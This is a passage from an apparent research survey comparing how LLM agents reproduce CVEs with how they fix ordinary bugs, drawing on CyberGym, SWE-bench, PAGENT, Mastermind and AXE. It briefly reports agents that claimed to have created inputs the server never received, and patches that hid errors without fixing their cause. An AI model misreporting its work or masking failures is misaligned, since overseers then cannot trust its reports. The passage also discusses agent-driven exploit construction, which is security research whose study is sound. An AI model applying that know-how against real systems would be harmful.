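Definitions of success vary a good deal in this field. The benchmark with the strictest definition has the lowest scores, though it also covers the most languages. *EnvPilot* (2026) criticises EnvBench, a set of 994 projects, for accepting a setup when its commands finish without an error and a static check of the code finds nothing wrong. Passing both checks doesn't show that the project runs. *EnvPilot*'s own benchmark has only 112 tasks, but it requires the agent to get at least one of the project's test suites to run.

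HerAgent's scores also depend heavily on its scaffold, which groups commands into stages, such as installing a language or the project's packages, and saves the system's state after each successful stage. If a later failure points to an earlier mistake, the agent can return to the state saved just before that mistake. When the same model instead rewrote the whole setup script after each failure, the success rate on SetupBench fell from 90.7% to 46.3%. CVE-GENIE had no such mechanism, so its result of 32 out of 60 would probably rise considerably with a newer model and a better scaffold.

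Multi-Docker-Eval comes closest to what a reproducer needs. According to *Speculative Forking* (2026), it has 334 tasks from 40 projects in nine languages and scores a setup with fail-to-pass tests, which work much like CyberGym's two-build check. *DockSmith* (2026) trained a model specifically to build environments and in February 2026 reported a 39.72% success rate on this benchmark, the best for an open model at the time. That rate is far below the scores in the table, which suggests that installing a project is much easier than getting it to show a particular bug.

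For ordinary source code, setup looks like largely the same skill in both tasks. The agent has to find compatible versions, install them and trace a late error back to an early choice. Installing the wrong version of Node for DataHub is much the same mistake as installing an already patched package for a CVE, except that only the first is likely to produce an error message. *DockSmith* also offers some direct evidence. Adding examples of environment building to the model's training improved its results on SWE-bench and raised its scores by up to 3.37 points on command-line tasks such as those in Terminal-Bench. Neither benchmark tests CVE reproduction, so the case that the skill carries over to reproduction rests on the similarity of the work.

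Reproduction then adds its own requirements, chiefly a vulnerable version and a way to observe the flaw. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) describes similar additional work for agents that must install tools such as fuzzers on top of a working project and then check that the output is meaningful. Firmware has much less in common with the rest, so practice at installing Python packages would probably do little to help an agent unpack a router's encrypted software and emulate its hardware.

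## Is locating vulnerable code the same work as localizing a bug?

Locating vulnerable code and localizing a bug begin the same way but end differently. In both, the agent searches the repository for words from the report and reads until it has found the relevant file and probably the function. An agent fixing an issue then needs to find a place where a change would solve the problem, and there are often several. An agent reproducing a CVE needs to find the exact operation that goes wrong and the conditions that make it go wrong.

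A reproducer can also succeed without locating the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz triggered every vulnerability in CyberGym by running random inputs. This is slow, though. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to expose vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. Agents in the early CyberGym experiments typically submitted only about ten inputs per vulnerability, so they had to read the code to have much chance of triggering it. A fixer can't skip localization, because it has to choose which code to edit.

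### Searching from the report

In one successful CyberGym run, GPT-4.1 received a description that named the faulty function, which reads an image format related to PNG, and explained that the bug occurs when one block of data in the file is too short. The agent searched for the function's name and found the relevant code by its fourth step. It would have started the same way on a SWE-bench issue that named a function.

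CyberGym's descriptions come from the developers who fixed each flaw, so they probably make the vulnerable code easier to locate than SWE-bench's user-written issues do. Wang and colleagues checked 150 of the descriptions and found that only six lacked the details needed to locate the code. A high CyberGym score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can find vulnerable code from a vague report.

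### Crash, cause and fix

A crash, its root cause and the fix can be in three different places in the code, because a program can keep running for a while after an error.

Suppose a program releases a block of memory in one function but keeps the block's address, and another function later uses that address. The sanitizer stops the program at the later use. The cause is the early release, or perhaps the failure to discard the address. Developers could fix the bug in either function, or in a third that controls when the other two run.

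This pattern is common in CyberGym. The sanitizer reported a use of freed memory in 118 of the vulnerabilities and a use of an uninitialized value in another 287. In these 405 cases, 27% of the benchmark, the mistake came before the crash and may have been in a different function.

Sometimes a vulnerability comes from missing code, so there is no faulty line to find. GDAL, a library for geographic data, passes JPEG images to another library, which requires GDAL to supply a set of error-handling functions. GDAL left some of them out, and the program crashed only when a corrupted image made it call a missing function. The maintainers needed three changes to fix this. Wang and colleagues gave agents the version with only the first change, and the agents could still crash the program at the same location.

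Someone could probably reproduce the GDAL flaw by knowing that corrupted images lead to the error handling, without knowing which functions were missing or where GDAL should have supplied them. Fixing the flaw would require knowing both of those things, but not how to corrupt an image.

Ordinary bugs can also have valid fixes in more than one place. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that made SymPy, a Python algebra library, give wrong answers when dividing polynomials. The developers fixed a function that converts fractions to polynomials. An agent instead added a check during the calculation that kept the original values whenever simplifying would change the result. Its patch passed the tests, but a comparison with the developers' patch would count its location as wrong.

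### How often fixers find the place

Majgaonkar and colleagues studied attempts on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified by three agent scaffolds: OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus. They compared each agent's patch with the developers' reference patch by file, by function and by block of neighbouring lines. A patch matched only if it changed every file, function or block that the reference patch changed, but extra changes didn't count against it. The table gives the range across the three scaffolds, with exact and near matches combined in the last row.

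| Share of patches that matched | Lite, solved | Lite, failed | Verified, solved | Verified, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file | 93.5–97.3% | 72.5–81.4% | 92.2–95.8% | 59.3–67.1% |
| Every function | 21.3–33.5% | 18.0–27.2% | 27.9–31.9% | 13.8–16.1% |
| Every block, to within five lines | 12.0–17.6% | 5.4–11.6% | 14.7–20.9% | 2.4–6.5% |

On SWE-bench Lite, even the failed attempts had the right file at least 72% of the time, so most of them went wrong after that step. About 70% of the successful patches missed at least one function in the reference patch, so a fixer doesn't need to find every function the developers changed. It needs to find a place where a fix can work, and comparison with a single reference patch is a poor measure of that.

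Closeness to the reference patch still predicts success, especially on Verified. On that benchmark, 53 of SWE-agent's patches matched every block to within five lines, and 49 of those (92%) solved the issue, compared with 67% of all its patches. The figures for OpenHands were 81% and 54%, and for Prometheus 80% and 55%. The link was weaker on Lite, where 46% of OpenHands' close patches succeeded, compared with 42% of all its patches.

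Agents that edit the same lines as the developers may succeed more often because they have probably reached the same diagnosis, and because the hidden tests were written with the developers' patch in mind. But easy issues may also have only one obvious place to edit, in which case closeness and success would be correlated without one causing the other. The comparison uses only the final patch, so an agent that read the right function and then edited a different one counts as having missed it.

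Deciding where to make the edit can be the hard part. In one issue in Django, a Python framework for websites, values came back as the wrong type. SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug. SWE-agent then tried to change how Django creates the class behind those values, and OpenHands changed how database fields and queries handle them. Prometheus changed how the values convert to text, which was simpler and followed Django's usual practice. All three agents had found the relevant part of the code, but choosing where to edit it required some idea of how Django should behave. Localization therefore overlaps with step 7, deciding what correct behaviour is, for a fixer but mostly not for a reproducer.

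Failed attempts missed the right file more often on Verified than on Lite, even though people had checked that Verified's issues were solvable. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, the share of failed attempts that had the right file was 81.4% on Lite and 59.3% on Verified. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that clearer tasks may expose weaknesses in the agents that noisier tasks hide.

There are also simpler explanations. Verified has fewer tasks with unfair tests, which an agent can fail even after choosing the right file and writing a good patch. Lite's problems are also more self-contained than Verified's. According to *Multi-SWE-bench* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), the 45 hardest tasks in Verified require changes to two files on average, and an agent that finds only one of two files is counted as missing.

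*Multi-SWE-bench* extended issue resolution to 1,632 issues in seven other languages, including C and C++, and tested adapted versions of three existing methods, each with nine models. All three methods missed the right files more often than they found them, and wrong localization caused a significant number of the failures. Some of these occurred because one method began by giving the model an outline of the whole repository, which didn't fit in the model's context window for certain TypeScript projects.

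The method adapted from the Agentless system found the right files more often than the adapted OpenHands, but it resolved fewer issues because its edits were worse. Finding the right files and editing them well are therefore at least partly separate abilities.

Differences in programming language complicate any comparison between SWE-bench and CyberGym. With the adapted OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 52.2% of the Python issues in SWE-bench Verified, but only 8.6% of the C issues and 14.7% of the C++ issues in *Multi-SWE-bench*. The C and C++ issues were harder on average, and the methods had been designed for Python. Still, CyberGym consists mostly of C and C++ projects, so if an agent struggles to navigate their code, the reason may be the language or the size of the files and have little to do with security.

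These results come from 2024 and 2025 models. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard run by the benchmark company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 resolves at least 97% of the tasks that people expected to take up to an hour, and 90% of those expected to take one to four hours. Jiang and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 resolves 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, where fixes usually span several files. To reach these scores, an agent must find a workable place for the fix in nearly every Verified task and most Pro tasks.

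### Giving a reproducer more information

One way to test how much localization matters is to tell the agent where to look and measure how much its score rises. CyberGym's four levels come close to this design, but the material they add also contains other kinds of help. Each level in the table includes everything from the levels above it, and the last three columns are a judgement about what an agent could typically learn from the new material.

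| Level | New material | Place | Path from the input | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code only | No direct help | No direct help | No direct help |
| 1 | Description of the vulnerability | Approximate | Seldom | Often in part |
| 2 | Output from a known crash, with its stack trace | Where the program crashed | The functions that led there | Little beyond the type of flaw |
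| 3 | Official patch and patched code | Where the developers made the fix | Little | Often, from a check that the patch adds |

*BountyBench* (2025) similarly varies difficulty by changing how much information agents receive, from no guidance to the specific vulnerability to exploit. Companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for its 40 vulnerabilities.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CyberGym, giving GPT-4.1 a description of the vulnerability raised its success rate from 3.5% to 9.4%. Part of this gain comes from specifying which vulnerability counts, not from making the code easier to find. Without a description, the agent may find a real vulnerability in the program and still fail because only one is accepted.

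Wang and colleagues counted how often GPT-4.1 searched for text or listed files. It did so an average of 31.7 times per run at level 0, 30.1 at level 1 and 22.1 at level 2. The trace provided at level 2 seems to have reduced searching by about a quarter, though some of that drop may come from runs that succeeded sooner and stopped. The average rose to 27.2 at level 3, perhaps because the agent now had a second copy of the code to look through.

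Agents also didn't always make good use of the trace. In one level 2 run on Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, GPT-4.1 repeatedly searched the same folder for a word from the description without finding anything useful. It was still looking for the relevant files when it reached its limit of 100 steps.

In 2026, Du and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 200 CyberGym vulnerabilities with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. With one attempt at each, it reproduced 47 (23.5%) at level 1 and 120 (60.0%) at level 3. Finding the code may not account for the whole difference of 36.5 percentage points.

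That conclusion doesn't follow, because level 3 also includes much of the answer to steps 5 and 6. The stack trace gives the agent most of the path from the input to the fault. The patch often adds a check on a size or a value, from which an agent can work out which inputs the old code mishandled. GPT-5.5 received the location, the path and the condition together, and was never tested with the location alone.

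Other results from the same experiments suggest that GPT-5.5 often failed for reasons other than not knowing where the vulnerable code was. With eight independent tries at level 1, it reproduced 126 vulnerabilities, slightly more than it did with one try at level 3. The description and the code were therefore enough for it to trigger each of those 126 flaws, although it often failed on the first try.

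GPT-5.4 mini gained much less from the extra material, which raised its success rate from 23.5% to 32.0%. The rate rose to 39.5% when GPT-5.4 mini worked from a short plan that a model had written from the level 3 material. The raw material already contained the location, so the further 7.5 points probably came from having a clear plan for what to do there.

Du and colleagues came closest to testing location alone. They used PAGENT, a system that analyses a program's code without running it, to identify likely vulnerable places, and gave these to the agents as hints at level 1. All three models in the table had eight attempts at each of the 200 vulnerabilities.

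| Model | Reproduced without hints | Reproduced with hints | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 141 | 7.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 109 | 122 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85 | 86 | 0.5 |

These gains are far smaller than 36.5 points, but they probably understate the value of knowing the exact location, because the agents received no hint when the analysis failed on a vulnerability. Eight attempts also leave less room for improvement than one, because an agent that first looks in the wrong place may later look in the right one.

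An agent can find the vulnerable code and still fail to trigger the flaw. In one CyberGym vulnerability, the image library of the SerenityOS operating system wrongly assumes that each part of a JPEG image contains all of the image's colour components. Claude Sonnet 4 had found the right file and function by its 16th step and wrote a detailed explanation of the flaw, but none of its inputs caused a crash. An earlier check in the same function apparently rejected the first input, and the agent was still trying new ones after 50 steps. GPT-4.1 triggered the same flaw at its 52nd step by altering a sample image from the project's tests.

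Sonnet 4's explanation might have been nearly enough to start writing a fix, but reproducing the vulnerability also required knowing which images would get past the check. Du and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-5.5's runs, where the most common failure was missing the exact triggering condition.

An experiment that gave agents only the name of the faulty function would measure localization better. CyberGym may no longer be hard enough for such a test with the strongest agents. The security company depthfirst reports in its post *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies have passed 90% at level 1, so any further hint could add less than ten points.

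## What does it take to make an input that triggers the vulnerability?

To trigger a vulnerability, an agent needs an input that passes every check on the way to the faulty code and then breaks the rule that the program fails to enforce. Working out a path to the fault and constructing the input are steps 5 and 6 of the list, and SWE-bench requires neither.

The natural way to find such an input is to work backwards from the operation that goes wrong, such as a read past the end of a block of memory. The agent works out which values would make the operation go wrong, then finds the code that calls the function containing the operation and notes the conditions under which the call happens. It repeats this for each caller until it reaches the point where the program reads its input.

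Suppose the path to the vulnerable operation has n checks, C₁ to Cₙ, and the operation is safe only if a condition S holds. The agent needs an input x for which C₁(x) to Cₙ(x) are all true and S(x) is false. In practice these requirements conflict, because a badly damaged file may well violate S but is even more likely to fail one of the earlier checks. A good triggering input is therefore often a file that is valid in all but one respect.

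Security researchers used symbolic execution and fuzzing to find such inputs long before language models, and *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) explains where these tools fall short. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along each path and solves them like equations. But the number of paths can double at every branch, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion paths. Fuzzers guess inputs instead. A purely random guess would match a four-byte file signature about once in 4.3 billion tries, so fuzzers work well only if someone supplies good sample files or a description of the format. An agent that can read the code can find the signature there and write it into the input.

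### An image file with one bad block

GPT-4.1's successful CyberGym run on MNG, an image format related to PNG, is a small example of the whole process. Wang and colleagues explain that the file needed one block that was too short, but it also had to begin with a valid MNG signature, or the program would have rejected it before reaching that block.

After locating the faulty function, the agent found a sample MNG file in the repository and installed a tool to inspect its bytes. It then wrote its own file with a correct signature and a malformed block. Nothing happened when the program read this file. The agent added one byte, and the sanitizer reported a read past the end of a memory block.

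Shi and colleagues describe a later run on the same function in the image software GraphicsMagick. The agent built a minimal MNG file, then wrote a patch and revised it until it passed every check. Building the file required knowing how an MNG file begins, but someone could probably fix the bug without knowing that, by checking the block's length before reading from it.

This was an easy case, because the description supplied the condition and the path was short.

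### Getting to the right code

Desai and colleagues give a harder example from GNU Binutils, a collection of tools for working with compiled programs. Its disassemblers turn machine code for many processors back into readable instructions, and the input determines which disassembler runs. The flaw is in the one for the TIC30 processor. The description named the source file and a function, so the code was easy to locate. But the agent's inputs selected the disassembler for a related processor, the TIC4X, so they could not have triggered the flaw.

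To the agent, such a failure looks the same as a nearly correct input, because the program exits normally in both cases. In this case, a coverage report, which lists the parts of the program that ran, showed that the TIC30 code had not run at all, so the agent corrected the processor setting and triggered the flaw.

Desai and colleagues designed PAGENT, whose location hints the previous section mentioned, around this kind of feedback. Starting from a known code location, PAGENT works out which functions can call which others and gives the agent a chain of calls from the entry point to the fault before the agent begins. After each failed input, it reports how long the program ran and how much of each function was executed. A very short run suggests that an early check rejected the file. In one case, the report showed that only 10% of a parsing function had run, and the agent traced this to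 an end marker it had placed in the wrong part of the file.

PAGENT also reports which entry point the program used. A project can contain several small driver programs for fuzzing whose entry functions all have the same name, and an agent that reads the wrong driver will misunderstand how the program handles its input.

PAGENT with the open model DeepSeek 3.2 succeeded on 130 of 203 CyberGym vulnerabilities (64%). An ordinary agent with GPT-5 succeeded on 56 (28%), even though it had the description and a stack trace. These results somewhat overstate PAGENT's performance, because more than half of the vulnerabilities came from Binutils, and because Desai and colleagues counted crashes of the vulnerable build and manually inspected some of them instead of applying CyberGym's two-build check.

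The comparison of PAGENT with and without its parts is more useful, since the model stays the same. Without the feedback from running the program, the number of successes fell by about 42% for DeepSeek 3.2 and 25% for DeepSeek 3.1. The agent still had the location and the chain of calls in these runs. But the chain doesn't include the conditions the input must meet at each call, so the agent had to infer them from the code and often got them wrong.

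*PoC-Gym* (2026) handles the same problem for Java. The agent writes a small program that uses the vulnerable library and prints a marker when it detects the expected effect. The marker alone would be weak evidence, so in its main setting the system also checks whether the vulnerable operation ran, and reports to the agent if it didn't.

### Why long inputs are harder

Wang and colleagues compared success rates by the length of the reference input, which is the triggering input OSS-Fuzz had found for each vulnerability. In their 2025 experiments with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, agents did best when this input was shorter than 10 bytes. They succeeded only around 10% of the time when it was longer than 100 bytes, as it is for 65.7% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of all the vulnerabilities, so if it reproduced 10% of those with long inputs, it reproduced about a third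 of the rest.

Wang and colleagues treat an input's length as a sign of how complicated the program's parsing is. Long inputs aren't hard to write, since a short script can produce a megabyte. But a program that fails on six bytes has probably checked very little before the fault, while one that needs several hundred may first have read a header, a table of contents and several nested records. The parts of such a file often have to agree with one another, so changing the size of a record means correcting a length field elsewhere, and each such rule is another condition the input must satisfy.

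Length is only a rough measure of how hard an input is to make, though. The input for the sqlparse flaw has to be long, but it only repeats one character. A very short input may be hard to find if it has to contain one exact value. Desai and colleagues also noticed that their agent's working inputs often differed in length from the reference inputs, so an agent's input doesn't necessarily have to match the reference length.

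Longer inputs are no longer a major obstacle for current models, at least as CyberGym measures it. According to depthfirst, Anthropic's Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026. Even if all its failures were on vulnerabilities with reference inputs longer than 100 bytes, it would have reproduced about 74% of those vulnerabilities. Companies now report scores above 90% for some systems, and the same calculation gives at least 85% for them.

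### Where attempts come to an end

The most detailed record of where agents fail comes from Du and colleagues, who published their experiments with the Mastermind system in July 2026. They used 260 CyberGym vulnerabilities for training and kept 200 others for evaluation. They scored each attempt by the furthest of these milestones that it reached:

| Milestone | Progress | Basis for the judgement |
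|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing meaningful | The agent's actions |
| 1 | Located the vulnerable code | The agent's actions |
| 2 | Constructed an input file | The agent's actions |
| 3 | Submitted it to the server | The agent's actions |
| 4 | The server accepted it | CyberGym's server |
| 5 | The target program ran without crashing | CyberGym's server |
| 6 | The program crashed in the wrong way | CyberGym's server |
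| 7 | Reproduced the target vulnerability | CyberGym's server |

Milestones 4 and 5 are hard to tell apart, so it is safer to combine them. Du and colleagues describe a milestone 4 result as an accepted input that doesn't crash the vulnerable build, which sounds the same as milestone 5. In most of their experiments, almost no vulnerabilities ended at milestone 5, but in a few experiments, dozens did.

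With eight independent tries and no separate planner, GPT-5.5 had 50 failures between an accepted input and a crash, 49 at milestone 4 and 1 at milestone 5. (The 49 comes from the paper's results table, where the figures add up to 200. The paper's discussion of failures gives 54.) The next table shows the share of vulnerabilities lost at each stage, out of those that reached it, for GPT-5.5 and the two other models that Du and colleagues tested in the same way.

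| Model | Lost before an accepted input | Lost before any crash | Lost between any crash and the right one | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 95 of 193 (49.2%) | 13 of 98 (13.3%) | 85 |
| GLM 5.1 | 6 of 200 (3.0%) | 78 of 194 (40.2%) | 7 of 116 (6.0%) | 109 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 200 (2.0%) | 50 of 196 (25.5%) | 20 of 146 (13.7%) | 126 |

All three models lost the most between an accepted input and a crash, and this is also the stage where they mostly differed. GPT-5.5 lost about half the share that GPT-5.4 mini lost at this stage, but it was no better at getting from some crash to the right crash.

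GPT-5.5 did not necessarily locate the code in 196 of the 200 cases. The server accepts files regardless of the agent's reasoning, so a file based on a complete misreading of the program can reach milestone 4 or even 6. Some of the 50 cases without a crash were probably failures of localization. Where the agent had them, PAGENT's location hints reduced the number of cases without a crash from 50 to 36.

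Du and colleagues also read through failed attempts. Most often, the agent had made a plausible malformed file that missed the exact condition, as with a FLAC audio reader and a RAR archive reader. Some agents understood that a large value mattered but produced files so large that the program timed out before it reached the bug. On one vulnerability in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, all eight tries were minor variants of the same wrong idea.

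A few failures had little to do with reasoning. Some agents claimed to have created an input when the server had received nothing. For three vulnerabilities, CyberGym's reference solution also crashed the patched build, so probably no agent could have passed. depthfirst reports similar inconsistencies and argues that they make the difference between 90% and 95% hard to interpret.

### Is choosing what to try the bottleneck?

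Du and colleagues argue that agents can already perform the individual actions, but fail because they choose the wrong approach. Mastermind therefore has one model, the planner, write a short plan that specifies where to look, what kind of input to build and how to check the result. A second model, the executor, then carries out the plan.

In the first experiment, GPT-5.4 mini reproduced 23.5% of the vulnerabilities with no plan and 39.5% with a plan written from CyberGym's level 3 material. The executor was the same, so the plan must have made the difference. But the level 3 material includes the official patch and a stack trace, so the plan could include the answer to step 5, and a rise of 16 points is about what one might expect from telling the agent much of the answer. When a model wrote the plan from the ordinary task description, the success rate was 24.0%, or one more vulnerability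 in 200 than with no plan, so a plan barely helped unless it contained something the executor didn't know.

Their trained planner is better evidence for the claim. Du and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the 260 training vulnerabilities, and rewarded it when its plans led the executor to later milestones. Although the planner had no access to patches in the evaluation, it raised GPT-5.5's success on the first attempt from 23.5% to 47.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 22.0% to 35.0%. It was trained only with GPT-5.4 mini as the executor, so it can't have helped GPT-5.5 just by learning that model's habits. With the planner, GPT-5.5 could evidently trigger many flaws that it failed to trigger when it chose its own approach.

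What the planner learned is less clear. The training and evaluation sets had no vulnerabilities in common, but they may have shared projects, since CyberGym often has several vulnerabilities from one project. Some of the gain could therefore come from knowing how a particular program parses its files rather than from a general strategy.

Over several attempts, a record of earlier failures helped even more than the trained planner. Du and colleagues separated the two for GPT-5.4 mini, with up to eight attempts per vulnerability:

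| Help for GPT-5.4 mini | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| Trained planner only | 45.5% |
| Notes on earlier attempts only | 53.0% |
| Both | 60.0% |

GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. With notes, it reproduced 154 vulnerabilities in 753 runs, compared with 126 in 1,600 independent runs. On one flaw in HarfBuzz, a text layout library, the independent runs kept returning to the same mechanism, while the agent with notes abandoned it and succeeded on the eighth attempt. With both notes and the trained planner, GPT-5.5 reproduced 169 vulnerabilities and lost fewer at both later stages. Of 199 vulnerabilities, 25 never produced a crash, and 5 of the other 174 produced a crash but never the right one.

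Wang and colleagues' older results fit this too. Four agent scaffolds, all using GPT-4.1, had similar scores on CyberGym but succeeded on different vulnerabilities. Together they reproduced 18.4% of the vulnerabilities, nearly twice as many as the best scaffold did alone. If the model had been unable to build the inputs, a different scaffold should not have helped so much.

In Cve2PoC, the system Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, a model scores the code and the approach separately after a failed attempt. The system repairs the script if it has a bug and makes a new plan if the approach looks wrong. This is meant to prevent an agent from refining an attack that could never work, or from abandoning a good one because of a typo.

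Cve2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. Without its planning module, it reproduced 53.7%, and the typical failure changed from faulty code to a wrong idea of how the vulnerability works. But the planning module also searches the source code for the vulnerable lines, so removing it removed localization too. The reduced system also used less than half as many tokens, so some of the drop may reflect less work.

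Du and colleagues are probably right that these agents seldom failed because they couldn't write a file or run a command. Calling the remaining problem "strategy" is less helpful, because the word covers both general advice, such as starting from a sample file, and a plan that specifies which field of a file to change and how, which already solves most of the reachability problem. The experiments don't separate the two, but the 24.0% result suggests that specific knowledge matters more.

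### When the agent knows the place

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding the code is the main difficulty, using 40 serious vulnerabilities in web applications. The system, also called AXE, received the vulnerable code's file and line numbers, the general category of the weakness, the source code and a running copy of the application, but not the CVE's description. The task was stricter than reproduction as defined here, because the agent had to cause actual harm in the test environment, such as reading data it had no permission to see.

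AXE succeeded on 12 of the 40, compared with 4 when it didn't have the location, the category and the source code. Sajadi and colleagues read the records of 25 of the 28 failures to find out why AXE had failed. They excluded the other three because they didn't suit the experiment; one, for example, involved an application with no public source code. Many failures had more than one cause.

| Cause | Failures, out of 25 |
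|---|---|
| Misread what the vulnerability permits | 15 |
| Chose the wrong entry point or interface | 11 |
| Didn't meet a precondition | 11 |
| Built the request or its contents badly | 6 |
| Repeated itself or ran out of attempts | 5 |

The agent's misreadings were often assumptions it could have tested. In six cases it was wrong about who had to be logged in or what they were allowed to do. In four, it took the category of the weakness too literally. For instance, it assumed that a flaw in handling file paths could only be used to read files, when the flaw actually let someone create or delete them. In three cases it wrongly assumed that the application had a particular defence.

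In web applications, preconditions play the same role as the checks in a file parser. One application would run the vulnerable code only after its settings were changed. Its responses indicated that the current settings were blocking the request, but the agent kept sending requests to the same place and never looked at how to change the settings. In another case, the agent sent malformed requests, got no useful answer, concluded that a defence had stopped it, and then sent more malformed requests.

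Sajadi and colleagues traced 19 of the 25 failures to the part of AXE that plans, which agrees with what Du and colleagues found for memory flaws. The comparison has limits. AXE ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, so its result of 12 out of 40 doesn't show what current models can do. AXE could also use standard security tools that generate request contents automatically, so the six badly built requests understate how hard it is for a model working alone to build requests. And web applications rarely require the agent to assemble a binary file byte by byte. An agent can know exactly which lines are at fault and still not know what those lines allow an attacker to do, and that narrower result should carry over.

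### How much of this is ordinary debugging?

Making an input that triggers the vulnerability involves working backwards through the program, much as a developer traces a wrong value from where it appears to where it went wrong. But a developer fixing a bug can stop at the first place where a change would solve the problem, while a reproducer has to continue to the program's entry point, because that is the only place where it can supply input.

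Many issues also include a working example, a few lines of code that show the bug. The fixer can run this code in a debugger and follow the path to the bug without having to reason backwards. In CyberGym's main setting, agents get no such example, and their whole task is to make one.

Desai and colleagues draw a sharper contrast, saying that reproducing an ordinary bug often requires only a call to the faulty function, while triggering a vulnerability requires an input that gets through a long and complicated path. They state this as background and don't test it. The contrast seems broadly right for these benchmarks, but the reason may have less to do with security than with where the input enters the program. SWE-bench's projects are mostly Python libraries, whose users call functions directly, while CyberGym's programs take a file and pass it through a parser. An ordinary bug in a PDF reader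 that appears only with certain documents would take much the same work to trigger as a vulnerability in that reader. The sqlparse vulnerability, by contrast, needed just one call with a long string.

AXE's failures look even more like failures to reproduce ordinary bugs, many of which appear only for users with a certain role or when a certain feature is switched on. A developer who can't reproduce such a bug has to ask which precondition is missing, as AXE's agent should have done. Coverage reports would help here as they did in Binutils, by showing whether the suspected code ran.

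None of these studies measured whether an agent that is good at constructing inputs is also better at fixing bugs. Du and colleagues leave open whether their planner's training would help with other software engineering tasks. An agent fixing a bug would have less use for some of what a reproducer learns, such as the layout of a valid MNG header. It would rely more on the condition S, which the patch has to enforce, and would need to know S more completely. One file with a short block is enough to trigger the MNG flaw, but a patch has to handle every such file.

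## What does it take to edit the code correctly?

Fixing a bug makes demands on an agent that reproducing a CVE does not. The agent has to make the program behave correctly for every input, including inputs the issue doesn't mention. It must work out what the program should do, choose where to change the code, write a change that fits the project, and leave everything else working.

SWE-bench tests an edit on a sample of inputs because testing every input is impossible. The fail-to-pass tests cover some of the behaviour that the edit should change, and the pass-to-pass tests cover some of the behaviour that should stay the same.

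A reproducer and a fixer may both submit any answer that passes the grader's checks, but the fixer has less freedom in practice. A test usually compares the program's result with an expected value that the developers chose with their own fix in mind. Checking for a crash leaves the developers much less room for such choices.

### Working out the intended behaviour

In one SWE-bench issue, Django's SelectDateWidget, a form element for picking a date, crashed when someone submitted a very large year, month or day. The issue didn't specify what the widget should return in that case, but the hidden test accepts only the text "0-0-0". An agent could reasonably make the widget return the submitted values, as it already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

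The example comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), which searched all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for tests like this. It calls a test overspecified if it would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Two models read each issue and its tests, and the paper flagged a task only if both judged it overspecified. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

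The models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). On average, the 30 best public submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

To check whether flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen those tasks' tests wherever the issue left a choice open. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so the 61% is an upper limit on how many of the patches were correct. Even so, those patches make up about a third of all failures across the 30 submissions, so unfair tests may explain much of what looks like bad editing.

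The newest models must pass most of the flagged tasks anyway. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified, failing only 25 tasks, so it resolved at least 92 of the 117. It may have inferred the expected details from the surrounding code, guessed them, or remembered the official fixes from its training data. Aggarwal and Hu raise these possibilities but don't test them. A high score on Verified is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work out from an issue alone what developers want.

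*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of SWE-bench Lite in which 10.0% of the 300 issues lacked something the agent needed, such as a required name or an exact string. A benchmark can supply such information itself. SWE-bench Pro adds written requirements to its issues, so part of step 7 (deciding what correct behaviour is) is already done. The two judges still flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks, although Aggarwal and Hu could not measure how often the judges were wrong there.

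Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited patches that passed every test in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 26.8% of them because they behaved differently from the official patch on some input. Some of those differences may be harmless, since two correct fixes can behave differently where the issue doesn't specify the behaviour.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026) found both problems in its own tasks. In one task, three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 made a function accept a second text format, as requested, and kept support for the old one. All three failed a check on the old format, but passed after the benchmark's developers repaired the test. In another, the tests covered only five types of error and accepted an incomplete patch that a broader set of tests rejected.

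### From a decision to a working patch

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) examined failures in more detail. It compared two agents, OpenHands and Anthropic's Tools + Claude, with Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four annotators studied 150 issues from Verified that at least one system had failed to resolve. They recorded 342 failures and sorted them into three phases, nine categories and 25 subcategories.

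The table lists the nine categories. The last column is a judgement about whether an agent reproducing a vulnerability could fail in the same way.

| Phase | Category | Example | Possible in reproduction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Misleading issue | Following the reporter's wrong idea of where to make the change | Yes, if the description is wrong |
| Localization | Superficial matching | Searching for a word from the issue and editing a related file that doesn't contain the bug | Yes, while searching |
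| Repair | Poor strategy | Hiding an error without fixing its cause | No |
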